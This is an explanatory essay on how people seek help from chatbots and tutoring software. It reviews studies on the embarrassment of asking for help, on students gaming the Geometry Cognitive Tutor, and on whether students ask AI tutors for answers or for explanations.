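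In a second experiment, 171 university students could choose whether to take the hints. The researchers had them read made-up science articles saying either that intelligence is fixed or that it can grow. Students who had read that it is fixed took fewer hints from the humanlike helper than from the plain one, and got more puzzles wrong. The helper's appearance made no difference to students who had read that intelligence can grow. If intelligence is fixed, needing a hint suggests a permanent lack of ability, so it makes sense that the first group would worry more about asking a helper that seemed human.

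A chatbot that holds a conversation, remembers what the user said and may speak aloud is much more like a person than a drawn face is, but it may not bring back much of the embarrassment. In the research on emotional support described earlier, people who chose to confide in an AI thought it far less judgemental than a human, although it talked like one. They may have learned from experience that a chatbot doesn't show impatience at a stupid question. The effect of humanlike features may also depend on the task. The puzzles in the experiment were supposed to measure intelligence, and *Don't Want to Look Dumb?* notes that such features have often increased help-seeking where achievement isn't at stake. A student practising for an exam with a chatty tutor is therefore closer to the experiment than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

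People may also judge different kinds of human likeness differently. In the six studies of *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, humanlike wording was mostly associated with impressions of warmth, while one set of more humanlike images was associated with lower ratings of competence. These results don't support a general rule about making AI more or less humanlike. A friendly tone might reassure a nervous student even if a face would not.

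Making an AI seem human may also affect how carefully people check its work. In a study led by Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (reported in Fortune, 2026), more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed a document full of errors. Each was told that a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee" had produced it. Those who thought it came from the AI employee found fewer of the errors. So giving an assistant a name and a job title might make its mistakes harder to catch, regardless of any embarrassment about asking it for help.

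### Help that nobody asked for

Many AI assistants now interrupt users with suggestions they didn't ask for. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, studied how this feels in two experiments with imagined scenarios. In the first, 761 full-time American workers imagined preparing a client presentation and getting help from ChatGPT or a colleague, either at their request or uninvited. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and their combined ratings measured how much the help threatened their view of themselves.

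| Helper | Threat when help was requested | Threat when help was uninvited |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Uninvited help was more threatening from either source, and people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or to use the helper again. In the second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI add-on for presentation software. An add-on that asked permission first felt about as threatening as one that produced a draft without asking, and both felt more threatening than help the worker had requested. Asking permission may not reduce the threat much, because the interruption already implies that the user needs help.

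More surprisingly, requested help from ChatGPT felt more threatening than requested help from Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people are used to exchanging favours with colleagues. If so, owing a favour has benefits as well as drawbacks. The accounts employee can tell herself that she will help the man at the next desk next month, but she can't expect to return a chatbot's favour.

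This threat is mostly to self-respect, so it falls outside the social cost of asking, as does the reluctance to consult written guidelines in Tessler and Schwartz's experiment. Workers may also have felt less competent beside ChatGPT because they thought it might replace them. They reported only how they would feel and what they intended to do, and many people who dislike being interrupted by an assistant presumably still use it.

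### Why it can pay to hide

If people risk being judged for using AI mainly when others know about it, they have a reason to hide it, and many do. Most of the 19 computing students interviewed in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) concealed their AI use from classmates and instructors, though eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. One worker in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) thought older colleagues looked down on AI and found it best "not to agitate them" by mentioning it. Another person, in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), talked openly with friends about using AI but kept quiet about it in the lab.

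Interviews like these can't show how common it is to hide AI use, and nearly 80% of the workers Atlassian surveyed said they were open about AI with managers and peers. Some may have exaggerated, but people can also be open about using AI in general and still keep particular uses quiet. The accounts employee might tell her manager that she uses a chatbot for emails but not that it wrote the formula behind the payment report.

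Hiding her use of the chatbot could also keep colleagues from catching its mistakes. The man at the next desk might have noticed that its formula ignored the quarterly change of format. The link between hidden AI use and errors that colleagues fail to catch is an inference, because none of the experiments above tested it.

She could be right to hide the formulas even when the office would be better off seeing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one formula in ten is wrong and her colleague would catch six in ten of the wrong ones. If she showed him 100 formulas, he would catch 6 errors. If each uncaught error does 50 points of harm, 10 of which fall on her, his checking prevents 300 points of harm in all but only 60 to her. If she also loses 1 point of reputation for each formula she shows him, she would lose 100 points to avoid losing 60, so she keeps the formulas to herself. Yet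 the 300 points of harm prevented would outweigh her 100 points of lost reputation plus another 100 points for his time.

Being open about AI may not secure his help either. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (Wu and Jiao, 2026) found, in a two-wave survey with 375 responses, that coworkers gave less help to people they thought worked more with AI. They tended to see the AI user as lazy or as avoiding responsibility. The paper also tested these judgements and people's willingness to help in a scenario experiment. So if the accounts employee hides the chatbot, her colleague may not help because he doesn't know there is anything to check, and if she mentions it, he may no longer want to help.

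She can get round this by asking him to look over the formula without saying where it came from, though he may then assume that she understands it and check less closely. On days when she would have struggled alone for twenty minutes instead of asking him, she loses no check by using the chatbot. Some people may even involve colleagues more. In the study Fortune describes, reviewers who thought a document came from an AI employee were more likely to ask another employee to review it, which made more work for the colleague but added another chance to catch the errors.

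## What happened when tutoring software made help free?

In the 1990s, American schools began using software in ordinary lessons that tutors pupils one step at a time. Pupils can click a button for a hint as often as they like. Nobody has to stop work to answer, and nobody expects a favour in return. The software logs every click, so researchers have a long and detailed record of what people do when help has little social cost.

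The logs show that when pupils could get help by pressing a button, they often rushed through the hints to reach the answer, but they also often kept getting a step wrong without asking for help. The logs can't isolate the effect of removing the social cost, because the button also removed the wait and the chance of refusal, and no comparison group had to ask a teacher for the same hints.

### How the help button worked

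Much of the research concerns the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program developed at Carnegie Mellon University for high-school pupils. Hundreds of American schools were using it by the time Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues described it in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*. The program splits each problem into steps, such as finding the size of one angle. It marks every answer immediately and comments on common mistakes, but gives hints only on request. Pupils can also open a glossary that explains each theorem in the unit with a short example.

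Suppose a diagram shows two angles side by side on a straight line. One is 118° and the pupil has to find the other. Each click on the help button brings up the next hint in a sequence like this invented one:

1. You need the angle next to the 118° angle. How are the two angles related?
2. Together they make a straight line. Look up "linear pair" in the glossary.
3. Two angles that form a linear pair add up to 180°.
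4. Subtract 118 from 180.
5. The angle is 62°. Type 62.

The third hint states the principle, and the fifth, the bottom-out hint, gives the answer, 62. A pupil who wants to learn might stop at the third and do the subtraction, while one who wants to finish can click through all five. Pupils use the same button for both instrumental and executive requests, so researchers have to infer which kind a pupil was making from how long each hint stayed on the screen and where the pupil stopped.

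The tutor also estimates the chance that a pupil has learned each skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate for linear pairs is 40%. The calculation assumes that pupils who have the skill answer correctly 90% of the time and that the others guess correctly 20% of the time. Out of 100 such pupils, 36 would have the skill and answer correctly, and 12 would guess correctly without it. A correct answer therefore raises the estimate to 36 out of 48, or 75%. A wrong answer lowers it to about 8%, and so does asking for a hint before trying. The real calculation also allows for what the pupil learns from the step itself.

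Only the first action on each step affects the estimate, so a pupil with no idea has a reason to guess before asking for a hint. As Koedinger and colleagues point out, a lucky guess earns full credit, and a wrong one counts against the pupil no more than a hint would have. So the help wasn't quite free, although the penalty for asking had nothing to do with what anyone thought of the pupil.

### Rushing through hints and refusing them

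Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger, two of the tutor's developers, used its logs to study when pupils asked for help and how they used it. Pupils viewed 68% of the hints before the last one for less than a second, which is too short to read a sentence about linear pairs. When they asked for help on a step, they went on to the last hint, called the bottom-out hint, 82% of the time, according to Koedinger and colleagues. Researchers call this help abuse, meaning that pupils use more help than their skill requires.

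The same logs contained many cases of help avoidance, where pupils don't ask for available help when they need it. After three errors on a step, pupils asked for a hint only 34% of the time. They hardly ever opened the glossary.

The scoring rule could explain why pupils guessed before asking, but not why they kept guessing after three errors, since by then they could take a hint without losing credit on that step. Some may not have known this. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues list mistaken beliefs that they think influenced pupils' choices, including that hints always lower the skill estimate and that "Only weak people ask for help". If pupils did believe the second, removing the human helper had not removed all of the social cost of asking. But click logs are weak evidence of what pupils believed. The pupils may have wanted to work the step out alone, as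 some of Butler's younger pupils did.

Pupils' rush to the bottom-out hint fits the earlier prediction that people will choose whole answers more often when it's no longer embarrassing. Ido Roll, who led much of this research, made a similar point in the American Federation of Teachers' *Studying the Ways Students Get Help with Classwork*. He thought online courses made it easier for reserved students to ask for help, but also made it easier than in a live class discussion to ask simply for "the answer". This is an experienced researcher's judgement, which the geometry logs can't confirm because they don't show what the same pupils would have asked a teacher.

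### Deciding which requests are unproductive

A pupil who clicks quickly to the last hint may be missing a chance to learn, or she may have recognised the theorem at once and want to confirm a number. To separate productive uses of help from unproductive ones, the researchers built a model of how a sensible pupil would use the tutor, which grew to about 80 if-then rules. Under these rules, pupils should ask for help when a step is unfamiliar, when they don't know what to do, or when they have made an error they can't fix. They should also take time to read each hint before asking for the next. The less they know about a step, the more specific the help they should seek, so a pupil who half remembers a theorem might open the glossary, while one who has never understood it should ask for a hint.

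The model evaluates the action separately from the answer. If a pupil with little skill types 62 after two seconds, the geometry tutor marks it correct, but the model can still count the action as a help-seeking error because the pupil was probably guessing.

An early version of the model, with 57 rules, classed 72% of pupils' actions as unproductive. Other researchers still quote that figure, but the model's builders decided this version was too strict. Its rules required pupils to take their time before every attempt at a step, yet in the logs, quick attempts by pupils who already had the skill were associated with large learning gains. The builders changed the rules to allow such attempts, even when the answer was wrong. The revised model flagged 17% of actions in its first classroom trial.

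The two figures come from different groups of pupils and different rules, so the drop doesn't show that pupils got better at asking for help. The lower figure is the better guide to how often they made errors in asking for help. Roll and colleagues found that pupils who made more of these errors improved less from a test before the lessons to one afterwards, with a correlation of −0.42. Differences in help-seeking errors therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in improvement, though they did not necessarily cause it.

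### Gaming the system

Some students exploit the tutor more systematically, using regularities in its feedback and help to get correct answers and move on. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) called this "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. Students may keep clicking for hints until the answer appears, or try numbers in turn, such as 60, 61 and 62, until the tutor accepts one. Across several tutoring systems, between 10% and 40% of students gamed the system at least some of the time, according to *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*.

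Baker and colleagues found that gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they observed. How often pupils gamed was as closely related to their final test scores as their prior knowledge was. The researchers found this partly by luck. The retrospective *Gaming the System* explains that they had set out to study off-task behaviour in general, and a study designed to test a single hypothesis would not have included gaming.

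Gaming may cause some of the poor learning, but pupils may also game for reasons that would have kept them from learning anyway. Boredom is one plausible reason. In two studies that Koedinger and colleagues review, bored students were about twice as likely to start gaming within the next three minutes. In a year of middle-school data, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in harmful gaming, compared with 16% for lasting differences between pupils. A pupil who games one lesson may therefore work properly through the next.

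Embarrassment seems a less likely cause. Koedinger and colleagues describe two studies that found no link between gaming and anxiety, and two that found no link between gaming and caring more about performance than about learning. However, *University students' achievement goals and help-seeking strategies* (2014) found that students who most wanted to avoid performing badly were more likely to go straight to the tutor's solution. This resembles the earlier finding about people who prefer dependent help. If wanting to avoid doing badly leads people to seek whole answers even from a program, making their requests private won't necessarily stop them.

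Baker's team also tried to discourage gaming with Scooter, an animated character who looked happy when pupils worked properly and increasingly angry when they gamed. If a pupil reached a correct answer by gaming, Scooter set extra exercises on the material the pupil had skipped. In a trial with 51 middle-school pupils in each group, observers saw 18% of pupils gaming in the classes with Scooter and 33% in the others, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the two groups learned about the same amount.

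Scooter's extra exercises seemed more useful than its angry expressions. Pupils who received the most exercises started behind their classmates and caught up, whereas pupils who gamed the software heavily without Scooter fell further behind. Pupils who saw more angry expressions learned no more than anyone else. The team did not assign the exercises at random, so something else could have helped those pupils catch up, but practice on the skipped material is a plausible cause. Pupils who received interventions generally disliked Scooter.

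### Teaching pupils to ask for help better

If poor help-seeking causes poor learning, teaching pupils to use hints properly should raise their test scores. The researchers tested this by adding a second program, the Help Tutor, which tracked how pupils used the geometry tutor and displayed a message when they broke one of the model's rules. A pupil who kept guessing on a hard step might see a suggestion to ask for a hint, and one who rushed might see advice to slow down. Pupils chose whether to follow the advice, because the researchers wanted them to build a habit that would last after the messages stopped.

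Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) report two classroom trials in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*. In the first, some of the 58 pupils used the ordinary geometry tutor and others also had the Help Tutor. The second, with 67 pupils, added a lesson on seeking help and exercises in which pupils predicted whether they could apply a theorem and then checked their prediction.

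Pupils with the Help Tutor made fewer help-seeking errors, read hints for longer and went to the bottom-out hint less often. Some of these changes lasted into the month after the second trial, when all the pupils used the ordinary tutor. Those who had received the extra support spent 12 seconds on a hint before asking for the next, compared with 8 seconds for the others. They also stopped earlier, at hint 2.2 on average rather than 2.6, although that difference was only marginally significant.

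None of this helped pupils learn more geometry. Both groups learned during the lessons, but their test scores were nearly equal in both trials. In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, a later review of this work, Aleven, Roll and colleagues again credited the feedback with making pupils' use of help more deliberate.

The *Towards Tutoring Metacognition* project considered several explanations for the disappointing scores. One was that the model corrected the wrong actions, but the errors it counted had earlier been correlated with poor learning. Another was that pupils' habits improved too little to affect their scores, but then the researchers would have expected at least a small difference in the right direction.

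They also suggested that pupils might use hints carelessly because they don't care about geometry. A pupil who doesn't care will click through the hints and learn little, which would produce the correlation even if the clicking did no harm. The Help Tutor could slow the clicking without making the pupil care. Scooter's results fit this explanation, since fewer pupils gamed the software but the class learned no more.

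Another possibility is that pupils read the hints without thinking about them enough. The model could check that a hint stayed on the screen for a reasonable time, but not what the pupil did with it. Four extra seconds are enough to read another sentence about linear pairs, but perhaps not to understand why the two angles add up to 180° or to recognise the same relationship in a different diagram.

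Finally, pupils may know how to use help well but decide that it isn't worth the effort. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes the researchers' comparison with people who prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the hints properly takes an extra minute now but saves half a minute on each of the next four steps that use the same theorem. The pupil would save a minute overall. But if the pupil values time saved later only a third as much as time spent now, the two minutes saved feel like 40 seconds. That is less than the extra minute of reading, so the pupil would click through the hints instead.

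The trials offer some support for this. Pupils in the second trial gave better answers to questions about how to seek help, but they made no better use of optional hints on a paper test. Koedinger and colleagues report that pupils often agreed with the Help Tutor's messages but disliked getting them, and thought pupils had mostly complied without adopting the advice. The longer reading times a month later suggest that pupils kept some of the habit, at least while using the same software.

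The accounts employee faces a similar choice when a chatbot offers to explain its formula. Reading the explanation might save her time next month, but her report is due today. Telling her that explanations are good for her probably won't get her to read it.

### When failing goes with better learning

The model's rules were based on the assumption that pupils who lack a skill should usually ask for help. Roll, Baker and colleagues (2014) cast doubt on this in a later analysis, *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*. They studied detailed logs from 38 high-school pupils who used the geometry tutor for two months. For each step, they recorded how the pupil used help and whether the pupil succeeded on later steps that needed the same skill.

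If a pupil clicks through to the answer on one problem about linear pairs and gets the next one wrong, that would count as evidence against clicking through. If the same pupil struggles alone with a problem about triangles and gets the next one right, that would count in favour of struggling. Comparing steps in this way reduces a weakness of the earlier correlations, which could arise simply because keen pupils both used hints carefully and learned more.

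On steps where pupils had little skill, repeated failure was associated with better learning than asking for help was. This was surprising, because one would advise a struggling pupil to ask for help.

Hints may be of little use to a pupil who doesn't yet know what they mean. "Two angles that form a linear pair add up to 180°" helps someone who roughly remembers linear pairs, but it could be one more thing for a complete beginner to work out. Nelson-Le Gall's account of beginners would predict this. Pupils can also learn from wrong answers if the tutor marks them immediately. A pupil who types 118 and sees that it is wrong learns that the angles aren't equal, and might start looking for another relationship.

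But the pupils chose when to persist. A pupil who keeps trying may partly understand the problem in a way the tutor's skill estimate doesn't capture, while one who asks for a hint may not understand it at all. In that case, the first pupil would do better next time even if failing taught them nothing. With only 38 pupils and no random assignment, the result is a reason to question early help for beginners, but it doesn't justify withholding it.

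In a study of a genetics tutor, by contrast, avoiding help early in a series of problems was especially strongly associated with poor lasting learning. Fancsali and colleagues (2018), who describe the study in *Intelligent Instructional Hand Offs*, take this as a reason to encourage pupils to seek help early. The genetics tutor's hints may have been easier for beginners to understand, or wrong guesses may have been less informative, but the two analyses can't show which explanation is right.

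Researchers call this problem the assistance dilemma: too much help leaves pupils with nothing to work out, too little leaves them stuck, and the right amount changes as they learn. The geometry tutor let pupils choose how much help to get, so they had to judge their own understanding when they knew the least. A fixed limit, such as three hints per problem, would prevent some abuse, but it would hurt the weakest pupils most because they tend to need the most help.

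Software can also try to predict when a student is about to waste time on a step and offer a hint without being asked. In one experiment, students who received these hints did better on the final test than those who did not, and they were less likely to go without help they probably needed. Harari and Amir found that uninvited help can feel threatening, but a well-timed hint may be worth some discomfort. Guardrails that make a chatbot give hints instead of complete answers are a newer attempt to solve the same dilemma.

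### Answers as worked examples

Pupils who click straight to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, aren't always avoiding work. Textbooks often teach with worked examples, in which readers study a full solution before attempting a problem of their own. A pupil who sees that the answer is 62 and then works out where it came from has made something similar, perhaps in less time than reading four hints would have taken.

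Some pupils seem to work out the reason for an answer after the software gives it to them. Koedinger and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Shih, Koedinger and Scheines in which spending a long time on a bottom-out hint was positively correlated with learning, but they think this applies to only a small number of pupils. Time on the screen is also an ambiguous measure, because a pupil could be working out the reason or daydreaming. If many were daydreaming, though, the correlation would probably be weaker.

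Aleven and Koedinger ran a stronger test, published in 2002, in which some pupils used the ordinary geometry tutor while others also had to name the theorem behind each step and were told whether they were right. Both groups worked for the same amount of time, so the pupils who had to name theorems solved only about half as many steps. In the final test, they did just as well as the others on ordinary geometry problems and better on questions that asked for reasons.

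They also did better on problems that didn't contain enough information to find the angle. Pupils who assume that two angles are equal because they look equal get these problems wrong. Explaining apparently helped pupils notice when a familiar method did not apply, which matters more for a new problem than remembering the last answer.

The explanations probably need feedback to have this effect. When a different version of the tutor asked pupils to explain steps in their own words but gave no feedback, pupils mostly ignored the request and gave few good explanations. With feedback, they learned to explain better, and the time they spent explaining did not harm their problem-solving.

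The experiment did not test bottom-out hints directly, since pupils gave reasons for steps they had solved as well as steps where they needed help. But it makes the worked-example argument more convincing. A learner given a complete answer can still have plenty to do if they are made to explain it. The experiment also suggests that the Help Tutor may have failed because making pupils read a hint for longer demands much less of them than making them give the theorem.

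### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

The geometry tutor's developers wrote its hints in advance and knew the correct answer to every step, so a pupil could accept an answer without checking it and never be misled. The logs show pupils relying heavily on hints, but because the hints were never wrong, we can't tell from the logs whether people check less when help is free. A pupil who clicks through the hints may fail to learn, while an accounts employee who accepts a chatbot's answers unchecked may also send her manager a wrong total.

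Pupils also had few ways to ask for help. If the second hint mentioned linear pairs and a pupil didn't know the term, they couldn't type "What does that mean?" They could only search the glossary or click for the next hint. Some of the clicking that looks like a demand for the answer may have come from pupils who wanted a simpler explanation, which a chatbot can give. But a chatbot can also write a whole report, not just fix one formula in it, whereas the tutor could give away only one small step at a time.

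The setting may matter as much as the software. Pupils used the tutor in class, where a neighbour might see the screen or the teacher might walk past, so asking for a hint wasn't completely private. They had to attend even if they didn't care about geometry, which may have made boredom and gaming more common than among people who choose to learn something from a chatbot. The software also didn't record help from classmates, so a pupil who made three errors and then asked a classmate would appear in the log to have avoided help.

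## Do people ask chatbots for answers or for explanations?

People ask chatbots for both answers and explanations. In recent studies of students, the share of executive requests (those for the answer or for finished work) ranges from 3.5% to about 64%, largely because researchers count different things and study different kinds of assistant. Geometry pupils could only click for the next hint, but people type what they want from a chatbot, so researchers can examine their requests.

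### How researchers count requests for answers

*Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,418 messages between 110 undergraduates and a chatbot during an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Vibe coding means programming by telling an AI in ordinary language what the code should do. The researchers labelled each message by what it contained, such as a question, a command, an error message or text pasted from the assignment. Two researchers labelled the same sample and largely agreed. The team then used fixed rules to sort the students' messages into four types.

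| Type | What the message contained | Messages | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire | A question on its own | 2,571 | Instrumental |
| Integrate | A question with code, results, an error or assignment text | 911 | Instrumental |
| Debug | An error but no question | 600 | Executive |
| Delegate | A command, code, results or assignment text, with no question or error | 5,504 | Executive |

By these rules, 64% of the messages were executive. That probably overstates how often students wanted the chatbot to do their work. If the chatbot asks to see a student's code and she pastes it in, her message counts as executive because it contains no question. The course also encouraged students to use the chatbot, and parts of the assignments told them to use it for chores such as formatting results.

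A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. Amoozadeh and Alipour (2026), in *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction*, sorted 830 prompts from 72 students in supervised programming labs into 18 types. Direct commands such as "Fix this code" made up 11% of the prompts, how-to questions 22%, and statements such as "I don't understand inheritance" 20%. How-to questions are hard to classify as instrumental or executive. If the accounts employee asks how to match two lists of payments, she may want to learn the method or just get a formula to paste.

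The 3.5% figure comes from *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), which studied 142,526 messages that 309 cybersecurity students sent to an AI tutor. The figure covers only requests for the full solution. Such requests were seldom worthwhile because the tutor had no access to the solutions and was told to guide students with questions. Another 23.4% of messages asked for help with debugging, 12.2% contained only pasted code or output, and 2.6% asked the tutor to write code. Rinja and colleagues' rules would class many of these as executive too. Counting all of them would raise the executive share to about 42%.

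Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) studied 98 German pupils preparing for a mathematics exam. In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, they report that an average of 25% of each pupil's requests were executive, meaning that they sought an answer rather than help with understanding. An AI model classified the requests, and experts were still checking its classifications. Pupils had to send at least six messages before they could finish, so a pupil who wanted only one answer had to find other things to ask.

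A person's request doesn't show how they use the reply. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined chat logs with records of 79 students' code edits in a web programming course. In 44% of exchanges, students put little thought into either asking for help or using the reply. They might paste in the task description, then copy the code that came back. But a student can also ask a careful question and copy the reply without thinking, or ask for the whole answer and then rework it.

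The executive share can also rise while requests for explanations increase. Suppose the accounts employee used to ask her colleague for three explanations and one finished formula a week, and now asks a chatbot for five of each. Her executive share has doubled from 25% to 50%, but she also asks for two more explanations a week.

### What stronger and weaker students asked for

Rinja and colleagues compared the quarter of students with the highest grades, who averaged 96%, with the quarter with the lowest, who averaged 86%. The weaker students used a larger share of their messages to delegate work, while the stronger students used a larger share to ask questions. But the stronger students also exchanged far more messages with the chatbot, about 200 each compared with about 105 for the weaker students. Counting how often each student went through two common sequences gives a different picture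 from the shares alone.

| Sequence | Share of three-message sequences, top quarter | Share, bottom quarter | Times per student, top quarter | Times per student, bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate, receive a solution, delegate again | 8.8% | 10.7% | 15 | 9 |
| Ask a question, receive an explanation, ask another | 5.6% | 3.6% | 10 | 3 |

The stronger students went through both sequences more often. They differed from weaker students mainly in asking more questions, so a teacher who tried only to stop weaker students from delegating might miss the larger difference.

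The chatbot often answered questions with explanations and delegated tasks with finished solutions. Rinja and colleagues conclude that it mirrors what students want, but its replies did not always match the requests. It sent 4,198 replies that explained or gave examples without solving the task, while students sent only 3,482 messages containing questions, so hundreds of these replies must have gone to students who had not asked a question. After a reply that explained or gave examples without solving the task, weaker students were 10 percentage points more likely than stronger ones to delegate next. Some may have seen the explanation as a delay, like the geometry pupils who clicked past the early hints.

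Across all 110 students, the mix of the four message types did not predict grades. However, students who pasted more assignment text had lower grades, and those who received more explanations had higher ones. The grades included assignments on which students could use the chatbot, so if delegating raised those marks but reduced learning, the two effects on grades could partly cancel out.

*Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* reports on 2,243 messages in 136 undergraduates' chats. High achievers more often delegated a task and then verified the result, while low achievers more often delegated and then retreated. The two groups also differed in what they were trying to learn, but these differences shrank once the researchers allowed for earlier grades, which suggests that they partly reflected existing ability.

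### Students who could press a button for the answer

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) let 885 students in an introductory programming course choose between explanations and answers. Their chatbot would explain ideas but not write or correct code. After starting a chat, students could press a "See Solution" button, which removed these restrictions and could show them the finished code. They had about a week to complete three short tasks, and their teachers had told them they were welcome to use the button.

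Half of the students never pressed the button. Another 18% pressed it on one task, 18% on two and 14% on all three. The share who pressed it was 39% on the first task, 17% on the second and 38% on the third. Students had the same privacy on every task, so the tasks seem to have made a large difference. The instructions for the first task told students to ask the chatbot to write the code, but the guardrails stopped it from doing so, which may have led some of them to press the button.

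Students who pressed the button for the answer on all three tasks averaged 66 in supervised exams. Those who pressed it once or twice did as well as those who never pressed it, averaging 72 or 73. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press it every time.

Weaker students also tended to work later. In the lowest quarter, 52% of code submissions and button presses came in the last day before the deadline. This does not seem to explain why they asked for more solutions, because students who started on the final day were no more likely to use the button (50% did) than most others. Only those who started on the first day were noticeably less likely to use it (35%), and the overall relationship with starting date was not statistically significant.

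Some students nevertheless said they pressed the button because they were short of time. One, who was submitting late, said they would have tried the problem first if they had had more time. The starting date is a poor measure of how rushed a student is, since someone can start on the first day with only ten minutes free or on the last day with a whole evening. Deadlines may therefore matter for some students, even though late starters in general behaved much like the rest.

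The most common reason for pressing the button was to get past a problem or check work. Some students worked backwards from the solution, and others compared it with their own. These uses are instrumental, meaning that the answer helps the student learn, as when some geometry pupils turned bottom-out hints, which give the answer, into worked examples. Other students said they had been lazy, and one told the teachers "don't give us the option to be lazy". Some students who didn't press the button thought using it would feel like cheating, even though they had permission. That discomfort could remain even if the request were private.

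### Why some students ask for answers

Weaker students, like Nelson-Le Gall's beginners, may know too little to ask a narrower question. Jin and colleagues' students reported difficulty breaking their problem down into specific gaps in knowledge. Among Tompkins and colleagues' longer conversations, 26% of the kind that tended to begin with general confusion included a request for the full solution, compared with 12% of the kind that tended to begin with focused questions. One student asked for the answer only after sending 13 messages about a bug. A researcher who read only the final message might think the student had wanted a shortcut all along.

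Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain why students ask chatbots for answers, though. Jin and colleagues found that students relied on the chatbot in similar ways whether or not they had mastered the relevant material. If they asked for answers only when they didn't know the material, they should have relied on it less for things they knew.

When Abdelghani and colleagues asked pupils to choose their goals from a list before the chat, about 12% chose getting the final solutions. Executive requests, which ask for the answer rather than help in working it out, made up 46% of these pupils' requests, compared with 19% for the others. Choosing a goal such as hearing concepts explained did not predict the corresponding kind of request. Pupils may have chosen such goals because they sounded respectable, or they may have meant to learn but struggled to ask useful questions. If they struggled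 to ask, practice might help. Valle Torre and colleagues tried teaching this skill in a school programming course.

Three surveys reported in conference abstracts also address motivation, but they relied on students' answers rather than records of their chats. *Help-Seeking 2.0* reports that, among undergraduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, executive requests were more common in students with low expectations of success, little interest and a stronger sense of cost. In this line of research, cost usually means the time, effort or stress a task demands, not the social cost of asking for help. Students who saw more practical value tended to use AI instrumentally. An accounts employee who sees no point in a report might likewise want it finished, whether or not anyone is watching.

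The largest of the three, *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, surveyed 1,015 American students about the kind of help they intended to seek. Students' attitudes, their sense of what others expected, and how much control they felt they had did not predict either instrumental or executive requests. Professors' encouragement was associated with students' sense of what others expected, but that sense was not clearly associated with the kind of help they intended to seek.

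How often people use AI may also be a poor guide to what they ask for. In *How, Not How Much?*, Tsarmpou, Gavroglou and colleagues surveyed 107 undergraduates and found that instrumental users were more engaged in their studies than executive users, although both groups used AI equally often. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether engaged students choose to ask for explanations or whether asking for them keeps students engaged.

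The evidence better supports the idea that struggling or uninterested students ask for answers than the idea that asking for answers makes students weaker. Both could be true, since a student who asks for an answer because she is behind may fall further behind as a result.

### Questions to an AI and to a human tutor

To find out whether people ask a machine for different things than they ask a person, researchers need to compare the two. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions improves writing performance*. During a writing task, some students could ask generative AI questions and others could ask a human tutor online.

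The students with AI asked significantly more questions than those with the tutor. They tended to ask one-off questions, whereas the tutor's students had longer exchanges. The AI group also asked more directly about concepts and procedures, while the tutor's students tended to request feedback indirectly. Both groups asked some questions to coordinate the conversation. Their other questions came mainly from gaps in knowledge in the AI group, and from a need to make sure that both sides understood the same thing in the tutor group. The more students' questions resembled those typical of the AI group, the better their writing was.

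This comparison appears to come from an experiment in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024). In 2023, researchers randomly assigned 117 university students to four groups. While revising an essay, 35 of the students had help from ChatGPT and 25 had help from a human expert. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these two groups asked different questions just because different sorts of people chose each helper.

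A direct question can be a request for an explanation rather than an answer. *Learning and Regulating with ChatGPT* (Fan, 2024) gives examples of what students typed during the experiment. "How can I make my essay formal?" is direct but instrumental, while "Please better link these two sentences" is executive. A polite request for feedback could be either, depending on whether the student wants comments or corrections. Cheng and colleagues' finding that students asked the AI more about concepts and procedures therefore doesn't show a rise in the share of executive requests. If anything, it suggests that privacy can make people more willing to ask about things they don't understand.

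Cheng and colleagues think students may have been less hesitant to admit gaps in their knowledge to the AI. Fan reports that students felt a lower social cost with AI than with the human expert. But the AI and the expert also differed in speed, ability, and how well they could guess what a student meant. One participant said a teacher would know what they wanted to ask even if the question was unclear. A student can send a human tutor an essay and ask for the tutor's thoughts, but might need to be more specific to get a useful reply from a chatbot, which could make questions to the AI more direct even if nobody felt embarrassed.

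Fear of asking may still help explain who uses AI. Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 database students for *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* and found that those who felt more threatened by asking for help used AI more often and for more activities. Students with a stronger habit of instrumental help-seeking also used it more often, while the link with executive help-seeking fell just short of statistical significance. The survey did not record which kind of help students requested from AI, so anxious students may have wanted explanations they were afraid to request in class.

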